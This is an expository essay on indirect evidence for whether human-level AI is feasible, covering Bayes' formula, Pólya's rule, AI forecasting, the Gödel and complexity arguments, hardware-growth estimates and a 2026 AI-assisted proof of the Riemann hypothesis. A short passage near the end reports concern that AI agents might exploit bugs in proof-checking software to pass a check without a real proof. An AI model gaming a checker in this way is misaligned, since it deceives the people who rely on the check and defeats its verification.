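# Indirect evidence for the feasibility of human-level AI: hardware growth, brain scanning, benchmarks and Bayes' formula

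## What the question is and how evidence bears on it

Human-level AI means a machine that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Nobody can test such a machine before it is built, so people who argued about whether it could exist, and how soon, relied on indirect evidence, such as the speed of their computers, what neuroscientists knew about the brain, and the games that programs had won.

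In May 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer developed at IBM, beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, 3.5–2.5 in a six-game match in New York. It was the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match under tournament time controls. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's own history of the project, attributes the machine's strength to brute force, since it evaluated 200 million positions per second. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, expert commentators had unanimously predicted an easy win for Kasparov. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted telling an introductory AI class a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best players.

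People disagreed at once about what the win meant. McDermott noted that many commentators rushed to deny that it had any bearing on the future of AI. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had taken a similar view in 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. The Spokesman-Review quoted him as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

How much the win should have raised confidence that people can build human-level AI depends on the exact claim and on how probable the win would have been if that claim were false.

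### Three claims under one name

"Human-level AI is possible" can mean that nothing in logic or the laws of nature rules out such a machine. It can also mean that a particular line of work, such as faster search or a computer model copied from a brain, would produce one. People often hear it as a forecast that someone will build one by a certain year.

Possibility in principle is the weakest of these claims. The forecast that the machine will exist by 2040 and the claim that a particular route works both imply it, so neither can be more probable than it is. Those two claims don't imply each other, because a route that works may take two centuries, and somebody may meet the 2040 deadline by a different route. Most of the argument is about feasibility, which means that people can build the machine by some route, however long it takes.

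Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, are among the few who keep the claims apart while putting numbers on them. They consider a general AI that surpasses human intelligence, which is a higher bar than human level. For each piece of evidence, they separate possibility, which they grant because no theorem or law of nature rules it out, from feasibility, by which they mean a working computer system. They assign a subjective probability of 50% to possibility and up to 75% to feasibility. They calculate an 83% probability that such an AI will come about, and add that no simple rule converts this figure into a date.

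The human brain is the clearest example of evidence that is relevant to one claim but not to another. It is a physical object that does every cognitive task a person can do, which is a strong reason to think that nothing in physics forbids human-level intelligence in a physical system. But people had the same brains in 1850 as in 1997, so this fact could not have helped anyone in either year guess when a machine would match them. By making it more likely that such a machine is possible, it slightly raises the probability of every arrival date, but it does not change the odds of 2010 relative to 2110.

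Evidence about one route to human-level AI can be just as limited. McDermott compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. His comparison was about what counts as thinking, but it also applies to routes. A flapping machine's failure to leave the ground was good evidence against flapping but almost no evidence against the possibility of flight. Similarly, showing that Deep Blue's kind of search could never handle ordinary conversation would rule out one route to human-level AI but would be almost no evidence that human-level AI is impossible.

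### Bayes' formula

Once the claim is fixed, probability theory gives a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change confidence in it. The rule goes back to Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century British clergyman. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence counts. The posterior, P(H | E), is its probability afterwards; the upright bar means "given". Bayes' formula connects the two:

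P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H)]

The numerator of Bayes' formula is the probability that the hypothesis is true and the evidence turns up. The denominator is the probability that the evidence turns up, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.5, and the evidence has probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The numerator in Bayes' formula is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The denominator is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, so the posterior is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such claims, 50 are true, and 45 of those come with the evidence. The other 50 are false, and 15 of those come with the evidence. The evidence therefore accompanies 60 claims, of which 45 are true.

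The formula has a second form that is easier to use in one's head. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. In these terms:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the example it is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.75.

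The odds form separates disagreement about priors from disagreement about how well a hypothesis predicts the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) notes that people with different priors can still agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the data, especially where they know how often such data occur when the hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) describes a medical test with the same likelihoods as above: it comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. Here, though, the patient belongs to a group with one sick person for every four healthy ones. A positive result is as strong evidence as before, but it raises the odds of sickness only from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

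P(E | H) and P(H | E) are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from American mortality figures for 2000, when 57% of the people who died were 75 or older, but a person of that age had only an 8.2% chance of dying during the year. Anyone who reasons "if human-level AI is feasible, computers will beat us at chess; they have beaten us at chess; so it is probably feasible" has mistaken P(E | H) for P(H | E).

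If seeing some evidence would make a hypothesis more probable, not seeing it must make the hypothesis less probable. In the worked example, the evidence is missing with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, so its absence lowers the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.125. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, equals the prior (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5). Anyone who would have become more confident in feasibility after a Deep Blue win therefore had to become less confident after a loss, though the drop could be small if everybody expected a loss.

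When the likelihood ratio is 1, the posterior equals the prior. *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a Bayesian Spectacles post by the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, gives an example. Trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes on Mondays, but also on every other day. Learning that they run every 15 minutes today is therefore no evidence that today is Monday, and the probability stays at one in seven.

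How impressive evidence looks does not affect how strongly it supports a hypothesis. An event with a probability of one in a million whether the hypothesis is true or false would astonish everyone, but it would not support the hypothesis. The same principle applies to evidence against a hypothesis. In 1997, many commentators held that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it searched through moves "blindly", without understanding them. McDermott replied that the computations of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind, since any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent. If he is right, blind computation is about equally probable in an intelligent machine and an unintelligent one, so seeing it should not change anyone's opinion about whether the machine is intelligent. McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent,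 but on other grounds.

### Pólya's rule

The mathematician George Pólya studied how people come to trust conjectures they cannot yet prove. In his basic pattern, if A implies B and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. Concluding that A is true would be a deductive fallacy, but becoming more confident in A is sound, with the exception illustrated by the Monday trains.

In *Is it plausible?*, Mazur (2012) retells one of Pólya's examples. Leonhard Euler conjectured that every number of the form 8n + 3 is a square plus twice a prime. He had no proof, but he could show that the conjecture would imply that every whole number is the sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). Euler already believed this second statement, though nobody had published a proof, and his belief made the conjecture somewhat more credible.

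According to Pólya's rule, confirming a consequence of a hypothesis supports the hypothesis more if the consequence was less credible without it. Lara and colleagues give the two extremes for a hypothesis A with a consequence B. If B would be hard to believe without A, finding B true brings A close to certainty. If nobody would doubt B even with A false, finding B true adds practically nothing to the case for A.

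The rule follows from Bayes' formula. If the hypothesis H implies the consequence E, then P(E | H) is 1 and the likelihood ratio is 1 / P(E | not-H), which grows as the consequence becomes less probable without the hypothesis. With a prior of 0.5, observing a consequence that had a 90% chance of occurring even if the hypothesis were false raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.53. The probability rises to 0.67 if that chance was 50%, to 0.91 if it was 10%, and to 0.99 if it was 1%.

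Pólya's main example was the discovery of Neptune. Uranus was straying from its computed path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. He wrote to an observatory, and on the evening his letter arrived, 23 September 1846, astronomers there found a planet within one degree of the spot. *Methodology*, a chapter on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's Princeton website, goes through Pólya's arithmetic. The known planets all move in nearly the same plane, so the new one would lie somewhere along a circle in the sky, and a random point on a circle falls within one degree of a given spot with probability 1/180. Without that restriction, the chance is about 1 in 13,000. Pólya's motto for such risky predictions was "More danger, more honor." Since 1/180 is the probability of a hit by luck, it goes in the denominator of the likelihood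 ratio, and even odds on Le Verrier's hypothesis would have become roughly 180 to 1.

The strength of Deep Blue's win as evidence depends on how surprising it would be to someone who thought human-level AI infeasible, compared with someone who thought it feasible. The win surprised nearly everyone who followed chess, but these two people might have been equally surprised, so general surprise is a poor measure of the strength of evidence. By Bayes' formula, evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis by the same factor by which the hypothesis raises the probability of the evidence. To apply this as a check, imagine a chess expert in 1990 who learns for certain that human-level AI is feasible. If the news would hardly have changed the expert's estimate of the probability that a computer would beat the champion by 1997, then the win should hardly change anyone's estimate of feasibility.

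Consequences of a hypothesis also differ in how they support it. Mazur gives an example from mathematics in which a success can even count against the larger claim. A mathematician tries to prove a general statement and proves a special case. If the proof fails as soon as one leaves that case, this may suggest that the general statement is false.

Judgments of this kind draw on what people already know. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, imagines a policeman who hears a burglar alarm and sees a masked man climb out of a jewelry store's broken window with a bag of jewelry. The policeman immediately concludes that the man is a thief, although he could be the owner, protecting his own stock on his way home from a masquerade. *Plausible Reasoning*, a draft of the book's opening chapters, explains that the conclusion is strong because innocent people almost never behave this way. Jaynes remarks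 that if policemen saw such scenes several times a night and the man was innocent every time, they would soon learn to ignore them.

The feasibility of human-level AI does not by itself imply that a computer wins at chess in 1997, or any other particular fact about the present. Evidence bears on the hypothesis only together with a further claim, called a background assumption and written K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of blood tests, which bear on a diagnosis only together with claims about how each disorder affects the blood. For chess, one such assumption was "chess requires thought", which Hofstadter held and later gave up. An indicator is something observable now that people offer as evidence about the future machine. Much of the argument over human-level AI has relied on three indicators: the growth of computer hardware, progress in brain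 scanning, and the success of machines on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each depends on its own K, which may be doubtful.

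## Stating the claim, and why a future machine cannot be tested

When scientists disagree about a claim, they usually derive a prediction from it, test it, and revise or drop the claim if the prediction fails. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, explain that this method was hard to apply to human-level AI because the claims were about the existence and properties of a machine that nobody had built or planned in detail. The lack of plans mattered as much as the lack of a machine, since engineers can predict a good deal about an unbuilt bridge from its drawings and their knowledge of how steel behaves.

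Because no human-level AI existed, forecasters also got no practice at predicting it. Armstrong and colleagues draw on studies of expert judgment, including James Shanteau's, which found that performance depends mainly on the kind of task. Experts do well when a task repeats, breaks into parts and gives quick feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive in 2020 had to wait fifty years. By these criteria, AI forecasting is close to the worst kind of task. Its only clear advantage, according to Armstrong and colleagues, is that people expect such forecasts to contain errors. The dated forecasts they collected are consistent with this assessment.

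### What building and failing to build can settle

The claim that human-level AI is feasible means that some machine can achieve it, so one working example would prove it. Failed attempts could not disprove it, however many there were, because the next team might have a faster computer or a better idea, and nobody can test every machine that people might ever build.

Powered flight is an example. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a 1903 New York Times article, "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". The article's writer reasoned from the thousands of years evolution might need to give a bird wings, and concluded that a real flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew two months and eight days later. Earlier failures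 had left open whether powered flight was possible, and the brothers' short flight showed that it was.

A deadline makes a claim easier to refute. If 2040 passes without human-level AI, everyone who predicted it by 2040 was wrong about the date, but human-level AI could still be feasible.

Failure to build the machine is still some evidence that it is infeasible. Suppose someone gives feasibility a prior of 0.5 and thinks that, if the machine is feasible, there is a 2% chance each year that somebody builds it. After 30 years without the machine, Bayes' formula lowers the probability of feasibility to 0.35, and after 100 years to 0.12, but it never reaches zero. Someone with the same prior who expected only a 0.2% chance per year would be at about 0.48 after 30 years. Two people can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same 30 years of failure if they disagreed at the start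 about how hard the machine was to build.

### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general objection to forecasts of this kind. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that social scientists could discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. He argued that what people know strongly affects what happens, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could would know it already. In his words, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." He thought this held for any predictor, including a calculating machine.

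Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents the wheel, so there is nothing left to predict.

Both arguments are strong against predictions of how a thing will work but much weaker against predictions that it will exist. MacIntyre's story depends on a description of a wheel already being most of a design for one. But people describe human-level AI by what it would do, and such a description contains no design. Similarly, the Stone Age speaker could have correctly predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

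If Anyone Builds It gives the modern example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 he wrote a letter to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Szilard did know roughly how a bomb would work, whereas AI forecasters did not know this about their machine, so the comparison makes their forecasts look slightly better grounded than they were.

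Popper's argument is a stronger objection to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. The date depends on how many undiscovered ideas are needed, and nobody can count those ideas without having them. But the argument is an equally strong objection to confident denials that human-level AI is possible. "No future idea will be good enough" is also a claim about future knowledge, unless it follows from something people already know. Physicists can rule out every perpetual motion machine, including those nobody has thought of yet, because all of them would violate the conservation of energy. Showing that human-level AI is impossible would require a principle of that kind.

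### Making a claim testable

Armstrong and colleagues' method for testing a vague or philosophical claim starts by extracting a statement that some observation could show to be false. Sometimes the forecaster has already supplied one. In an earlier paper from the same project, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges will be unable to tell it from a person in conversation. They see no need to reword it. Another author's prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040 needs careful reading first to establish what would count as one.

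Philosophical arguments are harder to turn into testable predictions. According to John Searle's Chinese Room argument, a program that only follows formal rules lacks the consciousness that people have, however well it behaves, so no behavior could refute the argument. Armstrong and Sotala still derive a prediction from it. Much of what people do involves consciousness, including talking about it, and seeming conscious is presumably easier for something that is conscious. Someone who accepts Searle's argument should therefore think a project based on modified human brains is more likely to produce something that seems conscious than one based on advanced algorithms.

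Extracting the claim from an argument often shows that it is weaker than it seemed. For example, Bruce Edmonds showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance, but this does not rule out AI, since a program could still beat every human in every situation that a human will ever meet. Armstrong and colleagues also warn against cheating at this stage, either by exaggerating an opponent's claim to make it easy to refute or by narrowing one's own to make it safe.

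The next task is to find an argument's unstated premises, including any that its author never noticed. Experts often misunderstand each other because they disagree about an unstated premise, and once someone writes it down, they can debate it directly.

Finally, one looks for consequences that will show up soon, which provides the link to near-term evidence that Armstrong and colleagues ask for. The two sides must also give the consequence different probabilities, since a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, met this condition. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, superforecasters, the people who consistently win forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025, which favored anyone who had said 23% over the superforecasters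 by ten to one.

### The Gödel argument

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that AI is impossible. Gödel had shown how to construct, in any formal system that contains arithmetic, a sentence G that is equivalent to "there is no proof of G in this system". If the system is consistent, it contains no proof of G, so G is true. Lucas took every computer to be such a system. He concluded that a computer could never recognize that its own G is true, while a human looking at the system from outside could, so no computer would equal a human mind.

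Nobody can test this conclusion as it stands, because it puts no limit on how well a machine might perform. Armstrong and colleagues draw a weaker claim from it, that self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs. In the 2012 version, they say the programmers will have to deal with the problem somehow.

Armstrong and Sotala then identify the hidden premise in Lucas's argument, which is that a real program on a real computer behaves more like an ideal reasoner, who has already proved everything that follows from its axioms, than like a human being. But people and programs both have limited time, and there are infinitely many things to prove. People also contradict themselves and can still reason. In an ordinary formal system a single contradiction makes everything provable, but logicians have designed some systems that tolerate contradictions, so a program could tolerate them too. Armstrong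 and Sotala add that nobody has written down a Gödel sentence for a human, so we can't be sure a human would see that it was true. They suggest it might by definition be a sentence that humans cannot recognize as their own.

Armstrong and colleagues stop once they have found the disputed premise, but Lucas's argument also predicts little about the near term. It is consistent with a machine proving any theorem that follows from the machine's axioms, and most theorems that mathematicians care about follow from standard axioms. If a machine proves a hard theorem of this kind, the likelihood ratio for Lucas's own claim is therefore close to 1. The proof is evidence only against the vaguer belief that machines lack mathematical insight, which some of the argument's admirers may hold.

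### The argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue without relying on Gödel that human-level AI is impossible. On their account, computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so no amount of computing power will reproduce a system's behavior without an adequate model of that system. They say human intelligence comes from a complex system, the whole human organism in its natural and social environment. Such a system keeps evolving, responds to context and never settles into equilibrium, and scientists can model it only partially and for limited purposes.

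The technical core of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if averaging one case over a long time gives the same result as averaging all possible cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth either grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%, with equal chances. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If players start with $100, their expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents.

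This matters for machine learning because developers train a model to make few errors on a sample of data. They can count on equally few errors on later data only if those data come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case occurs as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behavior and its environment are non-ergodic and never meet this condition, so no sample of past behavior is adequate, and a model's good test results don't guarantee that it will do well in new situations. They conclude that artificial general intelligence, their term for a machine that matches general human intelligence, is impossible.

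The physicalist reply has three steps. The brain is a finite physical system. The laws of physics govern how it changes over time. A universal quantum computer can simulate any such system to any desired precision, according to a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, building on work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. In principle, therefore, a computer could do what a brain does.

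Landgrebe and Smith answer first that Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture. They also say that the simulation would need information nobody can get, namely the equations and starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and a specification of the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and so would not be a predictive model of an open environment.

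That last answer requires too much. A living brain also follows a single trajectory, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that it can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. An exact simulation would respond the same way. Their point about missing information is much stronger. Here they accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the machine is possible in principle, but deny that anyone could build one by simulating a brain particle by particle.

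But their case also needs the premise that a machine can match human intelligence only through an adequate model of the system that produces it. Evolution produced human brains without using any mathematical model. Landgrebe and Smith count a trained neural network as a huge implicit model, which, like any other model, depends on its training data. Some of their opponents point to theorems showing that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that these theorems don't establish whether training will ever find the right network. The remaining question is whether a system that has learned from past data can cope with new situations. The lack of a guarantee that it can does not settle the question, since people also learn from a limited past without such a guarantee.

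Landgrebe and Smith distrust today's benchmarks, but they predict that machines will fail tests whose material developers keep out of training, renew continuously and cannot easily optimize for. They expect this because they think machines cannot cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training material. Lasting success on such tests would be evidence against their thesis that nobody will ever build human-level AI, and stronger evidence if the tasks were open-ended, but only building such a machine would refute it.

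### Grind and insight

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish progress by grind from progress by insight. Grind is hard work and resources, applied with confidence that they will be enough. Insight is a new and unexpected idea. Their main example of grind is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Grind is fairly predictable, and in this case the efforts of many engineers average out to a smooth curve. Most forecasts based on Moore's law assume that AI needs only grind. Deutsch, whose principle implies that AI is possible, has argued that building it will take a fundamentally new understanding of how knowledge works.

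The 2014 paper used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of insight. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how prime numbers thin out among larger numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years. Armstrong and colleagues asked how anyone would predict when somebody would solve it. They wrote that if building AI is as hard as that, forecasts of its date need much larger error bars.

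People did try to predict when it would happen. On the forecasting website Metaculus, a display from no earlier than November 2025 on the page for isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) shows 21 forecasters expecting a solution in December 2059. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had fallen to 2035 by mid-November. He thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier, because many users don't update their forecasts. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month before, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*.

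On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day.

In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge credits Claude with ideas as well as labor. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the real setting that resembled it. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. At one point the argument needed a long chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, an idea that Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says there were tens of such moments.

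The 2014 paper was right that nobody could date this insight, since even the last estimate was off by nine years. But all these forecasts gave dates that were too late. Needing an insight makes a date more uncertain in both directions, so it doesn't follow that the date is far off, though people tend to conclude this.

The Riemann proof also makes grind and insight harder to separate. A company can add grind by buying more computers and running its models on more problems. If new ideas come out, the supply of insight depends partly on money. In September, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, had already reported OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the same list of seven problems with million-dollar prizes.

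Some people have suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than everyone thought. They may be partly right. Before the proof, Scientific American ran an article titled *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, and a problem that few people work on can stay open for a long time without being as hard as its age suggests. But Häggström quotes a reply by Nate Soares, who grants the point and adds that radically more efficient AI algorithms might also turn out to be "easier than expected" to find. If so, the remaining obstacles to human-level AI may be smaller than they look.

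The proof partly tests the claims of Landgrebe and Smith, whose paper came out six weeks earlier. Nobody had written the proof before, so it was not in Claude's training material, and it was the sort of text they expected machines to be unable to produce. They could reply that mathematics, unlike human affairs, has fixed rules, and that a mathematician guided the work. This reply would protect their thesis about open-ended environments, but they would have to give up their broader claim about unfamiliar sequences of text.

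### When direct tests take over

Until 20 November, people could only forecast whether an AI system could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. After that, they could answer the question by examining the proof, which Alpöge had released in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is likely more than all the Lean code that humans have ever written.

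The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's shared library of mathematics, checked four things. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched the one in the library. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

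A test like this depends on the software that checks the proofs, and by 2026 some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug in it instead of finding a real proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. Breitner had never seen an agent try to exploit one without being asked to, but he wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, and by another of Gödel's theorems, set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Self-reference did therefore become a small problem for programmers, as Armstrong and Sotala had predicted on Lucas's behalf. Mathematicians who check proofs by hand have to make similar assumptions.

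The checks settled whether the proof is correct. They could not measure how much of it Claude would have found without Alpöge, or how well Claude does the many other kinds of work that human-level AI would have to do. The proof is therefore an indicator for the claim about human-level AI, as Deep Blue's win was, and using it this way requires its own background assumption about what success in mathematics implies for other tasks.

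Researchers can at least investigate those other tasks directly, because Claude exists and they can give it new problems. They cannot learn what its successors will do by testing Claude, so claims about those successors remain forecasts. But today's forecasters are much better placed than those of 2014, because they can study working systems, compare each new model with what they expected, and find out within months where they went wrong.

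## Weighing hardware growth

For decades, engineers made computers faster at a steady rate, mostly through hard, incremental work, so anyone could project computer speeds years ahead. This made hardware the favorite indicator of people who wanted to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They reasoned that the brain has a certain amount of computing power, that computers are approaching it at a known rate, and that machines will think as well as people once they match it.

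A blog post, *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, collects early examples of arguments from hardware growth. In *Intelligent Machines*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1977) called the lack of processing power AI's main hurdle, and thought that hardware equivalent to a human might be available in ten years for the price of a medium-large computer. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based on the same steady growth in hardware. A year later Dani Eder wrote that the brain had about a million times the raw power of computers at the time, and that computers would catch up in about 40 years.

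### Eder's sum

A million-fold gap in computing power is about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At two years per doubling, closing that gap starting in 1994 would take 40 years, until 2034.

If Eder's estimate of the brain is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by ten doublings, or 20 years, to 2014 or 2054. The date also depends on the doubling time. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* puts it at eighteen months, or perhaps as little as twelve based on the latest data at the time. At those rates, Eder's gap would close in 30 or 20 years respectively.

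Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 1,000 or more. Supporters of this argument can point out that an error of that size shifts the predicted date by only two decades, but two decades is half the length of Eder's forecast.

### How much computing a brain does

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers had written vision programs that do a similar job. He estimated that matching a retina takes about a billion computer instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much work per unit of volume as the retina.

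The *SingularityisNear Appendix*, from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, estimates that a functional simulation of all brain regions, which reproduces what each region does without copying its cells, would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil's estimate for simulating the important behavior of every neuron and connection is about 10¹⁹. Rathi (2022) explains in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that Kurzweil gets this figure by multiplying the roughly 10¹⁶ signals that cross the brain's synapses each second by the roughly 1,000 calculations needed to model each one.

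Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy compared several methods of estimating how much computing power would match the brain's. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to do tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that a human-scale simulation would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. They add that memory and the connections between processors are now the main bottlenecks, so operations per second alone may be the wrong measure.

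These estimates differ mostly because Moravec and Carlsmith estimated what it takes to match the brain's performance, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimated what it takes to simulate its neurons. The gap between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁹ is a factor of 100,000, or 33 years of doublings. Human-level AI by any route needs only the performance, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. But those figures also depend on how good the software is, so nobody can say how much hardware is enough without some idea of the program that will run on it.

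Rathi reports that Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer in 2021, did about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is 50 times Kurzweil's lower figure and a twentieth of his higher one. Human-level AI did not arrive when computers passed the lower figure.

### The missing premise

The argument needs the background assumption K that once there is enough hardware, the software will follow. Moravec stated it explicitly in 1977: "Suppose further that software development keeps pace". He thought it should, because big computers help programmers a great deal. The blog post objects that hardware and software have no common scale, so one can't be said to keep pace with the other, and that anyone who thinks software matters should forecast it separately.

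Vinge's *Technological Singularity* also acknowledges the controversy over whether people can create human equivalence in a machine, and says what should follow if they can. Quotations tend to leave out this condition. He used the hardware curve to estimate when such a machine would arrive, assuming that it was feasible.

The boldest form of K is that people already have the software and lack only a fast enough computer. A commenter under the blog post argued this for AIXItl, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXItl considers every possible program up to a maximum length as a model of its surroundings and acts on the ones that predict best. Rathi gives its running time as proportional to 2ˡ, where l is the maximum length in bits. Each extra bit doubles the work, so if a computer's speed doubles every two years, the programs it can handle grow by one bit in that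 time. Another commenter replied that the visible universe probably doesn't contain enough computing power to run a useful version.

A more modest version of K is that fast computers let researchers eventually find the software. In a comment on a later post by Yudkowsky, the writer Gwern takes Moravec's 1998 paper to mean that the hardware is a precondition and that serious research starts only when it is available. On this reading, the years after Fugaku are slight evidence against K, though they would be strong evidence against a version in which the software arrives at once.

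### What the growth says about feasibility

Let H be the claim that human-level AI is feasible, and E the growth of computing power between 1960 and 2010. Companies bought faster computers for payrolls, weather forecasts and video games, and they would have done so even if H were false. Someone might give E a probability of 0.80 if H is true and 0.78 if it is false, with the small difference reflecting money that AI research brought in. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.03, which raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.506.

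Hardware growth was stronger evidence of feasibility for people who had doubted that fast enough computers would ever exist. Suppose that someone in 1977 gave a 60% chance that engineers would ever build such computers, and a 50% chance that people could find the software if they did. The probability that human-level AI was feasible was then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Once the computers exist, it rises to 0.5. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3, because the computers' existence rules out one way that human-level AI could have been infeasible. Further hardware growth cannot raise this person's probability above 0.5, since all the remaining doubt is about software. Someone who was already sure in 1977 that the hardware would come has learned nothing about feasibility from its arrival.

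Hardware growth is better evidence of when human-level AI could arrive than of whether it is feasible. In 1985 the fastest supercomputers did roughly 10⁹ operations per second, so anyone who thought human-level AI needed 10¹⁶ could rule out its arrival that year. The growth curve can therefore give an earliest date, but how much later human-level AI arrives depends on the software.

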